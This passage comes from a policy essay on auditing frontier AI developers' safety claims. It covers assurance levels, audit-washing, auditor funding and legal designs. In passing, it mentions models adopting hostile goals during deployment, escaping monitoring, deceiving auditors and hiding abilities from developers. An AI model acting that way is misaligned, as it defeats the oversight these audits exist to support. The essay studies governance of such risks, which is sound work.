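Outsiders are already doing something like this with AI. In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that most developers' reports neglect the risk that an AI system that was well behaved after training might adopt bad goals in some situation during use, and that those goals might then spread. Redwood thinks this is the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently hostile in the near future. It found that Anthropic's report on an earlier Mythos model dealt with the problem reasonably well, but that other reports did not. Redwood didn't need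 to estimate a probability to make this criticism, and a developer can respond by explaining why the goals wouldn't spread or by adding a safeguard.

Redwood Research has also questioned the assumption in that earlier Mythos report that Anthropic's tests would probably have revealed a coherently misaligned model. Redwood thinks a catastrophe is unlikely with models at that level anyway, based on general expectations about them. If so, the report's verdict may be right even though the tests provide little evidence for it. Those expectations may no longer hold for later models, and the safety claim would then have to depend more on the tests.

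The reply is therefore right about contesting a claim. With a ranked list, outsiders know what to ask first, and the developer knows what it has to answer. For the August report, Claim 1 should be at the top because so many other claims depend on it. Whether the eight routes are sufficient and how likely monitoring is to catch a misbehaving model should come soon after. Anyone who disagrees with that order can say which claim would still hold if Claim 1 failed.

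A ranking is much less help in checking whether "low" is the right verdict. Two people could rank every assumption in the same order and still disagree about whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in ten. Attaching a number to each assumption can make an audit look more rigorous than it is. The 13% in the invented example came from ranges chosen to make the arithmetic easy. An auditor can use numbers like that to show that a conclusion is fragile, but not that a real system is safe.

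Ranking assumptions separately also brings back the weakness of the one-at-a-time test. Two assumptions in the middle of the list might each do little damage if wrong, yet overturn the verdict if both were wrong. The people ranking them should therefore also ask which pairs would be dangerous in combination, and whether any single fact would make several assumptions false at once. At Anthropic, one such fact was the setting that switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. People could recognize that danger without estimating a probability, but only if they knew the setting existed.

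## What a legal duty would have to settle

Anthropic chose to disclose the setting that had switched off its filters and the record of what they would have flagged. A law would have to let outsiders find such a setting at a company that chose not to disclose it. Requiring developers to undergo an audit would not be enough unless the law also settled who pays the auditor, what the auditor may examine and what happens after a bad result.

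### The proposals so far

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for a US law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Stanton (2026) describes them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model, and evaluators would work inside the company with "roughly employee-like access". The government could block release or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei also wants limits on the pace of AI development, which is a separate question from auditing.

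OpenAI's leaders published similar views on the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that these leaders want developers to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold of intelligence.

Congress hasn't passed any of this. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and say that AI will be a priority, but one academic Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. States have moved first, with Illinois joining California and New York in passing a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's modest start as a way to produce evidence about the risks so that later laws can be better.

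### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, offer the fullest plan for the audits themselves. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work if the law required audits. But Brundage and colleagues are open about how little a cheap audit can show. They divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence each can justify.

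| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Test one system and read some internal documents | Anything the company conceals, and gaps between its documents and its practice | Feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeat some of the company's own tests, remove safeguards, interview staff | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and hidden training runs | Expected by mid-2026 |
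| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Examine anything they choose and follow major decisions as they happen | Very sophisticated deception | Not yet; early 2027 at best |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Verify the computing hardware and inspect without warning | Entirely new ways of cheating | Not yet; late 2027 at best |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment claims seems to fall short of even AAL-1, because the reviewers worked only from the company's report and ran no tests of their own.

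Nobody knows how to deliver AAL-3 today. If a law required it, auditors would presumably do what they could and call the result AAL-3. It would be more honest to require AAL-2 and make auditors state what an AAL-2 audit can't detect.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can still misjudge the risk. Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap, for example, affected contractors, so an auditor who tested only the version sold to the public could have found every filter working.

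The scheme differs from a sensitivity audit in its starting point. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as verifying a developer's claims and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor who checked the bus spreadsheet against the council's accounting rules could pass it without hearing about the missed hospital appointments. A sensitivity auditor would also ask why the council had chosen the question the spreadsheet was built to answer.

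The gap is narrower than the definition suggests, because auditors under the scheme can set their own measures of success and widen the inquiry, and they must state the assumptions behind their conclusions. The scheme also covers harm from unreliable systems, which Anthropic's definition of misalignment leaves out, so an auditor would have grounds to point out how little "low" covers. But the people who might be harmed have no clear role in deciding which claims the auditor should examine.

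### What earlier audit duties produced

An audit can make matters worse if it reassures people without good reason. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing," where a company gets an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, and takes credit for complying with norms or laws it may be breaking.

When the US Federal Trade Commission settles privacy cases, it often requires the company to get an outside assessment that measures the company against goals it set itself. One such assessment suggested that Google had complied perfectly, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period. California's AI law carries a similar risk because it holds developers to frameworks that they write themselves.

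An independent and critical auditor isn't enough if the company can ignore the findings. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, under pressure from Congress and campaigners. Two years later, in a harsh 89-page report, the auditors called its approach "too reactive and piecemeal". The company promised to adopt more of their proposals but not all of them, and nobody could make it adopt the rest.

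In New York City, employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and must post a summary of the results. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, doesn't require employers to do anything in particular if the audit finds bias.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the figures. The city's consumer agency had reviewed bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency had received two complaints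 in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, only three reached the right place.

Applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists, so two complaints in two years may not mean that employers were obeying the law. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), when employers disclosed nothing, applicants often didn't know that a tool had screened them, and the agency struggled to spot violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

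An AI regulator could more easily identify the companies to watch, because only a few build the most capable models. Reading the audits would be much harder. If city officials overlooked most of the apparent problems in short summaries about hiring, a regulator without specialist staff would have little chance of spotting problems in a 186-page risk report.

The European Union's Digital Services Act has a stronger design. The largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. If the auditor isn't fully satisfied, the company has a month to say how it will carry out the recommendations, or to explain why it won't and what it will do instead. It must also publish the audit report and its response, although it can remove confidential information. These rules make it much harder for a company to stay silent than it was for Facebook in 2020, but the company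 has to answer only the auditor's objections.

The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, and it is hard to tell how much effect they have had. The European Commission's first fine under the Act, against X in December 2025, came from an investigation that began almost a year before those reports, so the audits can't have prompted it. They may still have led companies to fix problems that never reached the Commission. When these duties were coming into force, the German Marshall Fund warned that nobody had settled what an "algorithmic audit" was. Without a shared definition, readers can't easily compare companies' results.

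### Which companies and which claims

If a law required an audit only when a developer claimed that its risks were low, developers could easily avoid the audit by not making the claim. The law therefore has to require a safety claim at set moments. Amodei's moments are sensible because they include internal use. The law should also require a claim after a serious incident or the discovery that a safeguard wasn't working.

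Auditors can't examine every sentence of a risk report in depth, so somebody has to choose which ones they do. If the developer chose alone, it would probably steer them towards its strongest evidence. It could instead name the claims its verdict depends on, such as Claim 1 in Anthropic's August report, and the auditor could add others.

There has been more argument over which companies to cover. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory testing for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Quartz (2026) reports that the requirement would apply only to developers that also had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. In October, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, warned that a bill he said Anthropic had written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI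 Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

Sacks calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs but small ones can't. He is partly right about the costs, since a $1 million audit would take 0.1% of a $1 billion research budget but 10% of a start-up's $10 million budget.

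The financial conditions in the June proposal would exempt nearly all start-ups, so the objection is strongest against a law that relies on computing power alone. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit gradually covers ordinary companies. Anthropic suggests that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. As an example of a moving definition, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the strictest duties could apply to companies that had, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the best.

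But small models aren't always safe. VandeHei and Allen point out that people can download some of them and remove the safeguards. The law could put most of the burden on the original model's developer, which would also spare the many businesses that only adapt a model.

Capture can also happen after a law passes, when officials decide which tests count and who may run them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Nobody can establish Amodei's motives, but legislators can judge the proposals without knowing them, by looking at who would pay, who would be exempt and who would write the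 standards.

### Who does the work, and who pays

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, because they doubt that governments alone have enough skilled people or can move fast enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions this in its critique of a proposed American framework. It suggests that a government team might be quicker than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

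Either way, few people can do the work. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) and *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) both describe evaluators falling behind the systems. People who understand those systems often move between companies, research groups and government. Among those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one author has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author now works at the California office that receives developers' summaries of internal risks.

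A long ban on such moves would worsen the shortage. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor who has no shares in the company. They also suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. That remains true even if the fee doesn't depend on the verdict, because the auditor may want next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

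Alternatively, developers could pay a levy into a fund, and the regulator would choose the auditor. If five companies each needed two $1 million audits a year, the fund would need about $10 million a year. A company couldn't reward a friendly auditor with more work or drop a difficult one. The regulator could still favour auditors who caused it no trouble, so someone would have to check its choices.

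Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Its government-approved standards would give it legitimacy, and many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

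The new body could also test whether two auditors given the same evidence reach similar conclusions, a test that sensitivity auditing still lacks. A company shouldn't have to delay a product because of a verdict that another auditor would have reversed.

### Secrecy, publication and the duty to answer

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A leaked model could be misused without its safeguards, and published details of a monitoring system could help someone evade it. Giving more people access also increases the risk of a leak.

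Other industries manage similar risks. Companies planning a merger let selected people examine secret records in isolated "clean rooms", and an AI auditor could work on the developer's premises or on a monitored computer. Brundage and colleagues mention software that protects both the model and the auditor's tests. It has been tested with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they say, the auditor should count the refusal against it. This rule is important because companies could otherwise benefit from secrecy.

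The public needs less detail than the auditor but shouldn't have to trust the company's summary. Under the scheme, the board and sometimes the regulator would read the full report, and everyone else would get a summary the auditor had confirmed was fair. That might have prevented Anthropic from telling the public that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2 without saying how close to 2 the speed-up was. A useful legal rule would let a company remove a secret from the report but never let it hide that the verdict depends on that secret.

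The company also gets a chance to correct errors and dispute the findings before they become final. Outsiders need a similar chance if safety claims are to be contestable. *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, by Amodio, makes the broader case for including them. Amodio argues that the EU's AI Act recognises that AI is unpredictable, but then relies on risk categories, compliance checks and industry-led standards that assume experts can know and control it. Whoever writes those standards decides whose expertise matters and which harms count. Amodio fears that companies will turn their own priorities into technical requirements that appear objective.

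Amodio proposes sharing the work of regulation more widely, with more humility about what anyone knows. A company can't comply with a duty to be humble, so a legislator would need to turn the proposal into a procedure. For example, anyone could send the regulator an objection to a published safety claim, and the developer would have to reply publicly within a month. The Digital Services Act sets the same time limit for responding to auditors.

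Developers could face a flood of objections, particularly now that anybody can generate thousands with AI. The regulator could combine duplicates and reject any objection that didn't identify an assumption and explain how changing it would affect the verdict. It could also pay for an expert to help groups that couldn't afford one, as participants in the Dutch incinerator workshop wanted. Having to answer objections wouldn't automatically delay a developer's release, so a rival would gain little by inventing them.

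### Renewals and bad results

A yearly audit schedule like New York City's would be too slow for AI, but an AAL-2 audit could take most of the three to six months that Anthropic expects between its risk reports. Repeating the full audit for each new model would exhaust the auditors and still leave the results out of date.

Brundage and colleagues suggest matching how often something is checked to how fast it changes. Auditors might examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or incident as it happened, and use software to watch for changes in settings. Each conclusion would state the conditions it depends on and would lapse if any of them stopped being true. The contractor setting could have triggered an automatic warning on the first day. People still disagree about how large a change should require a new review, and companies would argue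 about that.

An audit can turn out badly for several reasons, and the law should not penalize them all in the same way. If an auditor finds that a developer lied about a safeguard, a fine is appropriate. If the evidence doesn't support the verdict, as METR found with two of Anthropic's arguments, the developer may have been honest but should supply better evidence or withdraw the claim. If the verdict would not hold under a slightly different assumption, the developer could add a safeguard or limit who uses the model until it has tested that assumption. If the auditor and the developer disagree about which harms matter, the developer should answer publicly but not be fined, because the auditor has no special authority on that question.

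*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes putting more pressure on the company by requiring it to obtain a licence before selling a high-risk system. The company would have to show that the system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction. At least a summary of its justification would be public. Malgieri and Pasquale doubt that fines are enough, since a rich company can treat a small fine as a cost of doing business.

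They also point out that withdrawing a product can hurt people who rely on it. When Italy's privacy regulator blocked the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, many users were distressed. They think the regulator was right to act, but that a check before release could have avoided the choice between two harms.

Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal covers uses such as hiring and policing, where a company applying for a licence can often use ordinary data to show how accurate or biased its system is. It is harder for a developer to prove that a catastrophe is very unlikely, so a licence for frontier AI would need a standard that an honest company could meet. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices, which would also help a small regulator.

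The law would also have to specify what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticises, a developer must submit a model for testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. But CAISI can't stop the release, and the developer can go ahead if testing isn't finished in time. An understaffed agency would then approve models by default. It would be better to keep existing limits in place until the regulator decides, so that a model available only to a few vetted customers stays with them. The regulator would need a second, final deadline, or it could delay the model forever.

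### Four designs compared

The lightest option is to encourage voluntary audits. These need no new agency, and METR's work with Anthropic shows that they can be blunt and useful, but the developer decides whether they happen and how much they reveal.

A law could instead require each developer to publish a ranked list of its assumptions, with a sensitivity statement identifying which ones, alone or together, would change the verdict if wrong, and where each range or judgement came from. This would take little extra work, because a developer that has thought carefully about its safety claim already knows most of this information. It would give critics specific assumptions to challenge, and would help them more if the developer had to respond.

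But nobody would have checked the list. A developer could describe twenty harmless assumptions in detail and omit the one that mattered. Its lawyers might also keep the list vague, for fear that an admission of weakness would be used in a lawsuit. Penalizing deliberate omissions and protecting employees who report them would help.

In a mandatory independent audit, a few outsiders would check the evidence. Everyone else would still depend on the auditor's account of anything secret, though they would find the claim more believable. The danger is audit-washing, in which an inadequate audit makes a claim look well supported. This is especially likely if the company chooses the auditor and the law requires no action after a bad result.

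Making a successful audit a condition of release would give the developer the strongest reason to produce clear evidence, but it would also make every mistake more expensive. Suppose a company earns $500 million a year from AI and expects a new model to raise that by 20%. Each month of delay costs it about $8 million, far more than the likely fee for an AAL-2 audit. A company with that much at stake will put heavy pressure on its auditor, and a rival or a hostile official could use the condition to keep a safe product off the market. The condition would also miss models that a developer never releases, unless the law covered internal use.

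| Design | Contestable? | Checkable? | Cost | Openness to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary audits | Only as far as the developer allows | Sometimes, for invited auditors | Low for the public | High: companies can pick a friendly auditor or refuse |
| Published assumptions and sensitivity statement | Yes, if the developer must answer | Mostly no | Low: mainly staff time | Moderate: vague or incomplete lists |
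| Mandatory independent audit | Partly; more so with public objections | Yes for auditors, partly for others | Probably $1 million or more per AAL-2 audit | Moderate: audit-washing, unless others choose the auditor and enforce the findings |
| Audit as a condition of release | As above, with more reason for the developer to answer | As above | Highest, mainly because of delay | High: pressure on auditors, political blocking and obstruction by rivals |

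A legislator could combine these options. Every covered developer could publish its assumptions, the most advanced could face independent audits, and release could depend on the audit only where a mistake might kill many people. This would also ease the shortage of auditors, since they could use the published lists and the public's objections to find the weakest assumptions and start there.

### Fixed standards and liability

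For some problems, a plain technical rule would work better than any of these designs. A law could require developers to keep safeguards on for every outside user and to store records of flagged content separately from the filters. An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon, without judging anyone's assumptions. Anthropic's filter gap would have been a clear violation of such a rule.

Fixed rules work less well when nobody knows what counts as safe. Brundage and colleagues warn that traditional standards take years to update, while AI can change within months, and that companies learn to meet them without reducing the danger. The old beryllium limit was easy to enforce but failed to protect workers for decades. An audit is most useful for questions that can't yet be reduced to a fixed rule, such as whether a model could hide its abilities from its developer.

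Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives the company a reason to be careful without any official having to understand the technology. Liability works best when accidents are common enough for insurers to price and victims can show what caused them. It works badly for a catastrophe, which could cost far more than the company is worth. Malgieri and Pasquale add that some wrongs are too serious for compensation to put right, and they want licensing to supplement lawsuits.

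Liability could also deter auditors. They have much less money than developers, and a company might sue them over a critical report that hurt its share price. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors would avoid the riskiest systems, so they recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They are more wary of protecting developers. A company that could escape lawsuits by passing a shallow audit would have an incentive to keep the audit shallow.
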